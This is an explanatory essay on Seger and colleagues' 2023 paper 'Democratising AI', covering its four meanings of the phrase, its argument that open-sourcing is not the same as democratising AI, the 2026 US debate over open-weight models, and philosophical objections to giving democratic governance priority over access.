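# "Democratising AI" by Seger and colleagues (2023): its four meanings, its argument about open-sourcing, and how both have held up

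## What are the paper's four meanings of "democratising AI"?

Companies, governments and researchers use "democratising AI" to describe several different aims. Some mean making AI tools cheaper and easier to access. Others mean enabling more people to build those tools, sharing the money the tools earn more widely, or giving the public a say in the decisions that shape them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates and names these four aims and examines how well they fit together.

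The phrase was common in the AI industry when Seger and colleagues wrote. Microsoft had announced an effort to "democratize" AI in 2016, and Meta used the word in 2022 when it shared a large language model with outside researchers. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers exchange models, described democratisation as its purpose. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Seger and colleagues thought the people debating these promises were talking past one another. They focused on how AI labs use the term because the labs strongly influence how fast AI progresses, who uses it and who profits from it.

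Elizabeth Seger, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Aviv Ovadya at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Divya Siddarth at the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in technology. According to their author note, Seger conceived most of the ideas and drafted most of the text, Siddarth conceived the part on profits, and Ovadya conceived and drafted most of the part on methods of democratic governance. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 22 March 2023 and the final one on 7 August, the day before the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in Montréal. The paper takes up eight pages of the conference proceedings.

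### Sharing a model

Arguments about democratising AI often depend on what a developer releases. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and modify it, but people without the weights depend on whatever service the owner offers.

In the paper, "model sharing" covers any access to a model's code or weights, and any ability to query, study or modify it. Seger and colleagues describe a range from systems the public can download in full to models that may be known only to a select group of developers. Most arrangements fall between these. A developer may run the model on its own servers and let others send it requests, admit only approved applicants, or publish some components and withhold the rest. Such arrangements can keep some of the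 benefit of outside scrutiny while lowering the risk of misuse.

"Democratising AI" uses "open-sourcing" loosely to mean letting anyone download, use and modify a model. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion, provided users accepted its terms. When a developer publishes the weights and little else, "open-weight" is more exact.

A developer's stated policy does not always determine who ends up with the model. Google Research published a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated art but withheld the code because it was concerned that malicious parties might use the images to mislead viewers. Within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, and then open-sourced the result. In early 2023 Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others approved case by case, but the weights had leaked a week later. Seger and colleagues conclude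 from these cases that one should judge a sharing policy by its likely effect rather than its intent.

### Use and development

*Democratisation of AI use* means making it easier for many people to use AI systems. This is what "democratisation" ordinarily means in technology. For example, people spoke of the democratisation of 3D printers in the early 2010s, when the machines became easier to buy and operate. Examples in AI include Stability AI's announcement that Stable Diffusion would "empower billions of people to create stunning art within seconds" and Microsoft's ambition to take AI "from the ivory towers".

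The main goal of democratising use is to spread its benefits, which range from entertainment to productivity at work. Some of these benefits have an equalising effect. A person who cannot afford a doctor, or lives far from one, may get medical advice from an AI system, and a person with little schooling may get help writing a formal complaint. Developers also have a reason to widen access, because a large public will use and misuse a product in ways that internal tests would not have covered, and what developers learn from this helps them improve it. The main methods are lowering costs and designing interfaces that need no training, though in some regions people first need a better internet connection. Seger and colleagues observe that companies which promise to democratise use generally charge for their more powerful tools.

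They are cautious about this meaning, concluding that making an AI tool accessible to everyone may not always be desirable. Their example is an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers have much to gain from using one directly, while a malicious user could easily use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If access to the tool were restricted, patients could still benefit from the medicines it helped find.

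The example suits the paper's argument because the legitimate users are few and easy to identify. Restricting a general-purpose chatbot would disadvantage legitimate users everywhere. For intermediate cases, "Democratising AI" suggests staged release, in which a developer releases successively larger versions and pauses between them to see how people use each one. Where the likely harm is severe, it accepts that responsible deployment may require restrictions.

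*Democratisation of AI development* means helping a wider range of people contribute to designing and building AI systems. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, argued that "everyone needs to build [AI] technology for themselves", because only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that wider participation would help innovation. He said people at technology companies cannot imagine everything worth doing with AI, so hundreds of millions or even billions of others should be able to build with it.

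Those two statements correspond to two of the goals the paper lists: building systems that serve diverse needs and speeding up progress. The first goal responds to a worry that a few labs, staffed from a narrow demographic, deploy products worldwide that work better for some groups than for others. Another goal is outside evaluation, based on the argument that if more people can examine a model, they will find more of its flaws.

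Sharing models is only one way to widen development. Developers and governments can also offer grants of computing time, or pay for education in countries and groups that the field has neglected. Developers can make smaller models that run on consumer hardware. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and H2O sell "no-code" tools that let people who cannot program build simple models. Somebody also has to organise the work, since Seger and colleagues argue that it is not enough to provide resources and assume that people will come. Their example is BLOOM, a language model that handles 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built it in a year through BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded. The volunteers were themselves AI developers, however, so BLOOM brought in many more specialists but did little to bring in laypeople.

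"Democratising AI" questions whether it is always good for more people to develop AI. Progress may become too fast for safety policies to keep up. Open-sourcing a model lets malicious users modify it too, and the terms of use are hard to enforce. Cheap access to computing power helps small research groups, but limiting that access is one way to stop a malicious group from building or altering a large model.

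### Profits

*Democratisation of AI profits* means spreading widely the money made by organisations that build and control AI. Its goals include softening job losses from automation and keeping the gap between leading and lagging countries from growing. Scott thinks it would be a failure if most of the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, expressed a similar hope without using the word "democratisation".

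Philanthropy is one method, but it is inconsistent and can worsen inequality when donors manage it badly. Another is taxation, with the state redistributing the proceeds, perhaps as a universal basic income. Seger and colleagues report a concern that taxes might not suffice if a few labs earned enormous monopoly profits. For that case they describe the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal whose authors include Garfinkel and Dafoe. A company that voluntarily adopted the clause would be bound to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%. A body called the Distributor would then find and fund projects that improve human welfare, through charities, infrastructure or national governments.

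The clause's threshold is one per cent of world output. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 projects output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, so a company would owe nothing under the clause until its annual profit reached roughly $1.26 trillion. The threshold rises as the world economy grows, and on the 2025 figure it was about $1.18 trillion. If the clause's drafters measured output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices between countries, the threshold for 2026 would be about $2.23 trillion. The clause therefore applies only in an extreme case, and it leaves the AI profits of ordinary years to taxation and charity.

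The third meaning is the one whose scope changed. The paper calls it the democratisation of AI *profits*. In a blog post about the paper, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Seger calls it the democratisation of AI *benefits*, credits Siddarth with suggesting the category, and includes benefits to communities that adopt AI as well as to those that build it. Profits are easier to measure, but the narrower term leaves some benefits outside the paper's scheme. For example, a patient who receives a medicine that researchers found with AI has not used the AI system, has not helped to develop it and gets no share of anyone's profits.

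### Governance, and a conflict between meanings

*Democratisation of AI governance* means spreading influence over decisions about how to use, develop, share and regulate AI to the people those decisions affect. Seger and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who hopes that the benefits of artificial general intelligence, access to it and its governance will be "widely and fairly shared".

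The general goal is that decisions about AI should reflect the will of the people they affect. Seger and colleagues want a democratic process to provide *legitimacy*, by which they mean that people accept the process as fair and well considered even when they dislike the outcome.

Seger and colleagues also give more specific goals. One is to reduce the power of any single company to decide alone which risks are acceptable, especially when competition pushes it to hurry. As a comparison, they cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting decisions at BP. Another goal is fairness. They expect that wider representation would help to prevent the racial and social bias that AI systems have reproduced in hiring, face recognition, lending and predictions of reoffending. They also want a way to handle questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how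 much risk to tolerate or what "dignity" requires of a machine. Public discussion might reveal agreement on some of these questions and show which others are better left to local choice.

In the first three meanings, "democratise" means roughly "make more accessible". The fourth concerns how people reach decisions, and a democratic decision can go against access. If the public decides through a fair process to restrict access to a certain kind of AI system, democratic governance calls for the restriction. But the restriction hinders the democratisation of development, because outsiders need some access to a model to build on it. A company that published the weights anyway would help democratise development while overriding a democratic decision. Democracies already limit access to some medicines in this way. Seger and colleagues give governance priority in such conflicts. They count open-sourcing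 among the ways to democratise development, but they warn against equating the democratisation of AI with wider access to it.

### How people use the word

The paper's evidence about usage is a selection of statements from interviews, launch announcements and company websites. Seger and colleagues did not sample these systematically or count how often each meaning occurs, so the paper is a good guide to what speakers can mean by "democratising AI", but not to which meaning is most likely.

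In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted uses of the term in research on machine learning (ML) and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, and three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, up to 24 November 2023. They collected every sentence containing the string "democra" and removed irrelevant hits, such as names of organisations and sample data, which left 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

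The most common theme by far was democratising something, which researchers wrote about in 213 of those papers. By comparison, 67 papers discussed what democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it, and 35 used the word for a mathematical procedure such as majority voting. One member of the team recorded what each of the 213 papers claimed to democratise, along with the cause and the goal. Of these papers, 59% named no cause and 75% named no goal. When researchers named a cause, it was usually a saving in computing power, time or money. The usual goal was access, or use by people without expertise. The team also read 30 of the papers in full and found none in which the researchers considered what they were democratising or planned how to do it.

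By contrast, papers in the sample that mentioned democracy in other contexts tended to use words related to deliberation, debate and decision-making. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that "democratization" in this literature is a misnomer for access, and repeat the advice of Seger and colleagues that people who mean access should write "access".

This is fairly strong support for the claim that the word mostly means access, but much weaker support for the four-part scheme. "Access" to research can mean using a tool or building on it, and the team's coding does not separate the two. Neither sharing profits nor public control of AI is among the most common goals they list. Their absence may partly reflect the search term, which would have missed researchers who wrote about participatory governance without using a "democra" word. The percentages for causes and goals are also based on one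 person's reading. Finally, the sample covers academics, whereas Seger and colleagues had companies in mind.

Other fields may use the word more broadly. Subramonian and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 35 articles on medical AI, in which Rubeis and colleagues found conceptions ranging from data access to governance. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, is harsher than either team about commercial talk of AI. Rehak argues that "democratization" there means broad access for businesses and has nothing to do with communities controlling or co-designing the technology. This claim rests on a critical reading of the public debate, without any counts.

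Governments have since taken up the phrase. India made it a theme of the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Before the summit, the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) defined it as making AI "accessible, affordable and usable for a wide and diverse set of users", including access to computing power, datasets and models. The government reports more than 38,000 high-end AI chips for rent at ₹65 an hour, and a national platform with 7,541 datasets and 273 models. In the paper's terms, this is well-funded democratisation of use and of development. The document also mentions widening economic opportunity, meaning jobs and access to markets, but it contains no plan for sharing AI companies' profits. Its passage on regulation covers a government cloud service, a licence for reusing public data and a data-protection law. These give citizens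 some safeguards but no influence over decisions about AI.

The summit's declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of 92 endorsing countries and organisations, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the participants recognised the importance of affordable access so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". They also took note of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The recipients are countries, whereas Seger and colleagues wrote about people, and a state can acquire chips and data without giving its citizens any say over them. The endorsers include China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, which are unlikely to have read "democratic" in the charter's title as a call for democratic control.

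OpenAI's use of the word in 2026 does extend to governance. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "Democratization" first of five principles and gives it two parts: access to AI for everyone, and key decisions about AI made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", rather than by AI labs alone. These correspond to the paper's first and fourth meanings, but Altman names no process through which the public would take part in the decisions. Sharing the wealth comes under a separate principle, "Universal prosperity", where he suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that a focus on access lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. It also says it is unclear how democratic decision-making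 would work while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying.

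## Is open-sourcing a model a way of democratising AI?

Open-sourcing a model helps to democratise AI in some of the four senses, but it does little to spread influence over decisions about AI. Seger has made this argument in four texts, which differ in how much they claim. "Democratising AI" warns against confusing democratisation with better access, and says that even democratising development involves much more than spreading models. In a blog post about the paper, Seger discusses a single release and concludes only that it is "not clear" whether Stability AI made AI governance more democratic by open-sourcing Stable Diffusion. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues first made the general claim in September 2023, when they wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open-sourcing AI "should not be conflated with democratizing AI". Seger (2024) made it one of two main points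 in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, an article for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs.

The September 2023 paper, whose 22 authors include Ovadya and Garfinkel from the earlier one, is mainly about the risks of open-sourcing foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its central argument is that some future models will be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, because malicious users could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues did not claim that any model of the time was too dangerous. Their point about democracy doesn't depend on the argument about risk, since a company could open-source a harmless model without giving the public a say in any decisions.

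In the two later texts, open-sourcing is one form of model sharing, model sharing is one method of democratising development, and democratising development is one of the four kinds of democratisation. But a developer can share a model through an online service, a government can help more people develop AI by paying for education, and a tax can spread profits without anyone sharing a model. Open-sourcing is therefore only a part of democratising AI, and Seger adds that people oversimplify when they treat it as a necessary step.

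The chain does not show how much open-sourcing contributes. It also runs only through development, whereas according to the September paper, open-sourcing contributes at least somewhat to all four kinds of democratisation.

### What open-sourcing does for each kind

Of the four meanings of democratisation, open-sourcing a model does the most for development. Developers outside the large labs can learn from an open model and keep up as methods change. But open-sourcing does not give them the chips, data, money and staff needed to train the next one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues put the computing cost of training a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, with a projected rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. They quote Widder and colleagues, who point out that developers make important editorial decisions when they build a model from scratch, and that even the most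 open release does not give others the means to do the same.

Open models have improved greatly since then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind the best closed models on average. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Both users and the developers who adapt existing models have benefited substantially.

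Development of new models remains concentrated. Chinese developers made seven of those eight models. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University finding cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). American developers made 59 significant models that year, Chinese developers 35, and France and the UK one each, by the count used in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Mozilla also checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can modify such models but cannot fully retrace how the developer made them.

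Open-sourcing can also strengthen the company that does it. Outside developers improve the model without pay, and the company can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a related strategy among Chinese AI companies, which give away the weights, sell the surrounding technology and profit from customers' dependence. In both accounts, the public gets a useful model and the company gains influence over what people build next.

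Finally, open-source developers are unrepresentative of the public. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues describe them as fairly similar to one another in wealth, culture, gender and location, though often better than technology companies at including others. When power moves from a lab to these developers, it spreads mostly to people with technical skills that few others have.

Open-sourcing democratises the use and profits of AI less directly. It lets developers tailor a model to different needs, but most people also need someone to build an interface they can use. It affects profits because users can keep money they would otherwise have paid the developer, and because rival products built on the open model put pressure on the large labs' prices. This pressure is weaker if nobody outside those labs can afford to train a leading model.

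Open-sourcing does the least to democratise the governance of AI. It lets a wider research community influence the direction of development, but gives the rest of the public almost no new say over how companies and governments use, share or regulate AI. To give the public more say, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues look to democratic processes for companies' major decisions and to regulation by democratic governments.

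This verdict on governance is a little too harsh. The same paper treats outside evaluation as a separate benefit of open-sourcing, but evaluation matters for governance too. A university or a journalist with the weights can test a model without the company's permission, and legislators can act on the results. A company can also give selected auditors access to a closed model, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose friendly ones. Although open weights don't give citizens a vote, they can make it easier for citizens and their representatives to learn what they are deciding about.

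### Stable Diffusion and a public Swiss model

Stable Diffusion came from a private company. Mozilla describes a contrasting case in Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

| Kind of democratisation | Stable Diffusion | Swiss national model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Outsiders could modify the model on consumer hardware | Outsiders can also study the data and rerun the training, if they have enough computing power |
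| Use | Anyone could run it who accepted the company's terms and had the skill or a suitable interface | Anyone can run it who has the hardware and the skill or a suitable interface |
| Profits | Users paid nothing for the weights, but the release created no way to share the company's own income | Users benefit from public investment, but private AI companies' profits stay where they are |
| Governance | One company decided to release it | A public body decided to release it |

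Mostaque defended the release of Stable Diffusion by saying that Stability AI trusted people and the community, rather than wanting a "centralised, unelected entity" to control the technology. Seger finds this ironic because Stability AI was also unelected, and it decided alone to give everyone a system that can produce art but also damaging fake images of real people.

Mostaque's statement was partly true, because Stability AI had less control over the model after releasing it. Users could easily disable the first version's safety filter. Seger and colleagues note that Mostaque was defending a way to disperse control, not discussing who should decide to do so. But the people whom users might depict in fake images had no part in the decision to release the model, and no later vote could have withdrawn the copies. Stability AI also kept control over its next models. According to Seger, Dreksler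 and colleagues, it removed inappropriate content from the training data for later releases instead of relying on a filter.

Open-sourcing a model makes its governance only somewhat more democratic when the developer is a public body. Voters can hold a public body to account indirectly, through the government that funds it and the laws that bind it. Legislators can ask why it chose certain data, or refuse to pay for the next version. The published data and code make such questions easier to ask. Voters and legislators have no comparable power over a private company that shares its weights.

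However, being able to hold an institution accountable for a decision afterwards is different from influencing it. Mozilla praises the Swiss consortium and two other projects for their independence from AI companies, saying that none of them "asked permission". It does not describe any process for the Swiss public to discuss whether to build the model or what to release. If the consortium consulted people or acted on instructions from elected representatives, the project democratised governance to that extent. Otherwise, a public institution made a generous decision on the public's behalf. Either way, people outside Switzerland can use the model and may feel its effects, but have no vote over the consortium.

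### Withholding a model

A company that keeps a model to itself is also making a decision for everyone else. Seger and colleagues give the example of DeepMind, which kept its Chinchilla model completely private. They attribute labs' restrictions on access to concerns about misuse and competition.

If a company keeps a model completely secret, outsiders cannot use it or build on it, but the company can still profit from using it in its own work. As for governance, the same people decide whether to withhold the model or publish it. Withholding a dangerous model may well be right, but neither choice currently has to go through a public process. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also points out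 that release depends solely on the developer's judgment.

Withholding a model leaves more room for a future democratic decision than publishing it does, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. This helps only if someone outside the company knows the model exists and has the authority to act. Meanwhile, the company gains from exclusive use, and people who might have benefited go without. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues themselves warn that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

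Tim Scott's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) makes a similar criticism of two open letters from July 2026. In one, technology companies called for wider adoption of open-weight models. In the other, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development of the most advanced models. Scott argues that the companies would remain in charge under both proposals, spreading their models through the economy under the first and helping to write the rules under the second. This is a prediction, and a government could prove it wrong by setting limits without deferring to the companies.

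### What access gives people

Supporters of open-sourcing can reply that open weights give people control over a model as well as access to it. A person who runs a model privately can change how it behaves, and the developer cannot alter it, raise its price or shut it down. People gained similar control when 3D printers became cheap, because they could choose what to make, design their own objects and exchange the files without asking a manufacturer.

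This power is a form of self-government, but over one's own use of a technology, while democratic governance concerns decisions that bind other people too. Seger observes that democracy does not let everyone do as they like, and gives speed limits and restrictions on firearms as examples. But democracies also protect individuals from majorities, and Seger and colleagues count constitutional protections among democratic processes. One could therefore argue that democratic governance should protect a right to run some models privately, though that right would need limits where private use seriously endangers others.

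Privacy matters most for people whose own government threatens them. Alex Gladstein argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026) that dissidents and journalists cannot safely use services such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that run them can read users' requests, governments can demand the records, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. Many people also lack the kind of bank card that closed services usually require. An activist who runs an open-weight model on a laptop avoids these problems.

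Gladstein is an advocate who has spent two years helping activists use AI, and the evidence comes mostly from that work. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Still, the argument shows a gap in the case against equating access with democracy, because people under an authoritarian government have no democratic process that could decide about access for them. A model they can run in private may be their only influence over AI. But their government can download the same model, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues list coercive surveillance among the possible misuses of highly capable models.

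Others value openness because it reduces dependence on a few companies. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents it as a path to long-term independence and more agency over AI. Mozilla's examples include a small model that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence is written to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Here a community gained control over AI partly by restricting what others can do with its data, which supports the distinction between democratisation and unrestricted access.

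People who don't rely on a model's original developer can still depend on other companies. Hugging Face, where many people find open-weight models, now belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA, as Gladstein mentions while praising the acquisition.

### The 2026 debate on open-weight models

In July 2026 these arguments became part of a dispute over American policy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported the debate that followed over banning Chinese open models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the US administration was reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models.

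On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, though OpenAI was not among the first. Anthropic had not signed. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper to adopt, increase competition, spread the economic gains and free customers from relying on one provider. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

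According to Mozilla, the US government had debated and decided against a ban on Chinese open-weight models by September. In October, Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, and described procurement restrictions and support for American open models instead.

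The distinction between access and governance settles some of this dispute. The letter's arguments concern use, development and profits. The "control" it promises is customers' control over their own systems, not a say in public decisions that affect everyone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the same narrow sense when he said that AI and its use need to be democratised. Yang Chen reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Brockman welcomed more models and more use. These may be good aims, but a government can restrict open weights without acting undemocratically. A restriction is not democratic merely because a government imposes it, however. A law passed after public debate has a stronger claim to be democratic than an executive order drafted in consultation with a few companies.

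The distinction cannot show how dangerous open models are. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues expected attackers to benefit more than defenders as models improve, because attackers can remove safeguards while developers struggle to get fixes adopted. The letter's signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights, but argue that defenders need equally capable models and that wider scrutiny will expose more flaws. Settling this disagreement would take evidence about actual attacks and defences. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. Defenders may therefore have only a few months to prepare before a new capability becomes freely available.

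Some of the disagreement is narrower than whether to ban open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". People who agree with him on this can still disagree about which models have dangerous capabilities.

They can also disagree about what a ban would achieve. Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would leave other countries using Chinese models, some of them less safe, and would weaken Washington's position in negotiating shared safety standards. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Participants in a fully democratic process would still have to judge whether these forecasts are correct.

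## Why does the paper put governance first, and is it right?

Seger and colleagues put governance first because they think wider access to AI is good only when it suits the people it affects, and they rely on democratic processes to find out whether it does. This is a good reason to decide publicly about models that could seriously harm other people. It explains less well why access matters, because access can benefit people nobody has consulted, and a fair vote can approve something harmful.

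The argument has five steps:

1. Wider access to AI, or to the money it earns, can help people or harm them, so it is not good in itself.
2. Its value in a particular case depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect.
3. Democratic processes, such as referendums, citizens' assemblies and public hearings, bring those interests and values into decisions.
4. If such a process would restrict access, the democratisation of governance therefore takes precedence over the other kinds.
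5. The word "democratisation" implies that a democratic process would choose wider access, so speakers who mean only access should say "broad accessibility".

Seger and colleagues mention restrictions that societies already accept, such as laws on certain medicines, treaties on nuclear weapons and the regulation of hazardous laboratories. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues make a similar argument in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, using the examples of 3D-printed plastic guns and a 1950s children's science kit for measuring the radioactivity of uranium.

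These examples show that wider access can be harmful, but they don't show that democratic approval makes a restriction right. A ban on selling nerve gas would protect people even if a dictator imposed it. Acosta-Navas and colleagues still want a democratic decision, because they think democratic governance has value in itself and is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. Evidence could support or undermine the claim about outcomes, but their short essay offers none.

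The paper's first version was bolder. In the draft of March 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that widespread use and development of AI, on its own, "holds no moral value". By August they had deleted those words and added that wider access can have beneficial and harmful consequences. They also wrote in the draft that we should not let one unelected entity control the most powerful technology in the world, but in the final version they call this "perhaps unwise".

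Seger and colleagues were right to delete the stronger claim. Someone who gets sound medical advice from an AI system is better off whether or not the public has approved the system. The weaker claim, that access is not inherently good, still means that a company cannot justify a release just because it widens access. It also allows restrictions where the harm outweighs the benefit. But restricting a useful system deprives people of its benefits, so the public needs a reason to do it.

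### Interests and votes

The argument uses two standards. One is whether wider access serves the interests and values of the people it affects, and the other is whether a fair democratic process would choose it. Seger and colleagues come close to separating these standards when they write of "societal preferences (ideally determined through democratic processes)". The word "ideally" suggests that the preferences exist independently of the process and that the process might fail to find them.

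A hypothetical vote shows how the standards can diverge. Suppose a company's release of a model would affect 100 people, of whom 60 would gain 1 unit of well-being each and 40 would lose 3 each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the release passes by 60 to 40, but total well-being falls by 60 because the gains add up to 60 and the losses to 120. If instead 40 people would gain 3 units each and 60 would lose 1 each, the majority would block a release that would have raised the total by 60, and the paper would give that restriction precedence over access.

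Seger and colleagues can reply that they want a legitimate process and never promised that it would produce the best decision. The 40 losers might accept the vote as fair even if they think the result is a mistake. Such a process matters because people who will go on disagreeing need a way to settle disputes that the losing side can accept. But this reply explains only why the majority may decide, and the release still does more harm than good.

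Seger and colleagues could also say that a simple majority vote is not a well-considered process. If the majority had to listen to the minority first, and 11 of the 60 changed their minds, the release would fail by 51 to 49. But they might not change their minds. And if Seger and colleagues called any process that imposed such losses unfair, they would be judging the process by its effects on people's interests, and those effects would then be the more basic standard.

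Acceptance is an unreliable sign of fairness. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses a sociological idea of legitimacy, which depends on whether power *appears* to follow rules and to have a justification. A rigged process can appear to do both, and even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. The argument in "Democratising AI" therefore requires processes that are fair as well as accepted.

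Another possible fix is to change how votes count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. In the invented vote, each winner's vote would count as 1 and each loser's as 3, and the release would fail by 120 to 60.

They prove a general result of this kind. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. That person's vote between x and y then has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes in their own interest, the weighted votes for x minus those for y equal the difference between the two options' totals of f(I), so the option with the higher total wins. But whoever sets the weights has to know everyone's gains and losses, and could then calculate the totals without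 a vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also support weighted votes but argue that there are serious objections to setting the weights this way.

The fourth step has a more practical weakness because it gives precedence to what a democratic process *would* decide, and most releases happen without one. A company that wants to release a model can easily claim that the public would have agreed, and so can a government that wants to ban it. The case for precedence is much stronger when a process has taken place.

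### Who counts as affected

Everyone in the invented vote belongs to one electorate, but a model can affect people in many countries. Suppose the 100 voters live in the developer's country and the release would also leave each of 100 people abroad 1 unit worse off. The voters at home approve it by 60 to 40, but all 200 people affected would reject it by 140 to 60. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that existing democratic institutions work only for decisions that stay within democratic countries. They suggest consulting a representative sample of an affected region or even of the world, but they give no rule for deciding who is affected enough to count.

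Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone subject to the decision, for example because it coerces them. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) notes that both principles would extend democracy far beyond national borders.

The all-affected principle, which is closer to the paper's wording, also has odd results. A person's choice of whom to marry may deeply affect a rejected suitor, but the suitor should have no vote on it. Nor should job candidates vote on whom a university hires. *Who Should Decide?* therefore separates who makes a decision from how they should make it, including whose interests they should consider. On this view, a legislature could have a duty to consider the harm a model does abroad without having to give foreigners a vote.

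The same work raises a deeper difficulty for Seger and colleagues because it treats democracy as a set of institutions justified by other values, such as equality, self-determination, security and basic rights. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly think that who should have a say over AI depends on why we value democracy. If that is correct, the value of access cannot ultimately come from democratic governance. Access may sometimes serve equality or self-determination directly.

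### Access that a majority dislikes

Individuals may also have a claim to some kinds of access regardless of what the majority wants. Masley makes this liberal objection to some critics of data centres and chatbots in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, which does not discuss Seger and colleagues. Masley contrasts "pluralist" democracy, which stops any group from imposing its idea of a good life on the rest, with "homogenizing" democracy, which looks for the majority's values and makes everyone live by them.

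In one of Masley's examples, a town is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, and its residents vote on everything that anyone builds there. The Muslims would probably not get permission for a mosque. Masley also thinks it obvious that a society should permit a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest don't care about.

The paper has a problem if wider use of AI is acceptable only because the people it affects accept it. If half of them hate chatbots, a vote to ban chatbots would override the people who find them useful. The constitutional protections that Seger and colleagues accept could prevent this, but the paper does not specify which uses of AI they should cover. *The Right to AI* (2025) defends a right to take part in decisions about data, the objectives of algorithms and redress, but a person could exercise that right fully and still lose access to AI if the vote went against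 them.

Masley's objection is weaker where one person's use of AI endangers others. Masley accepts this, and compares extreme risks from AI to a neighbour's access to nuclear weapons, which the public should control.

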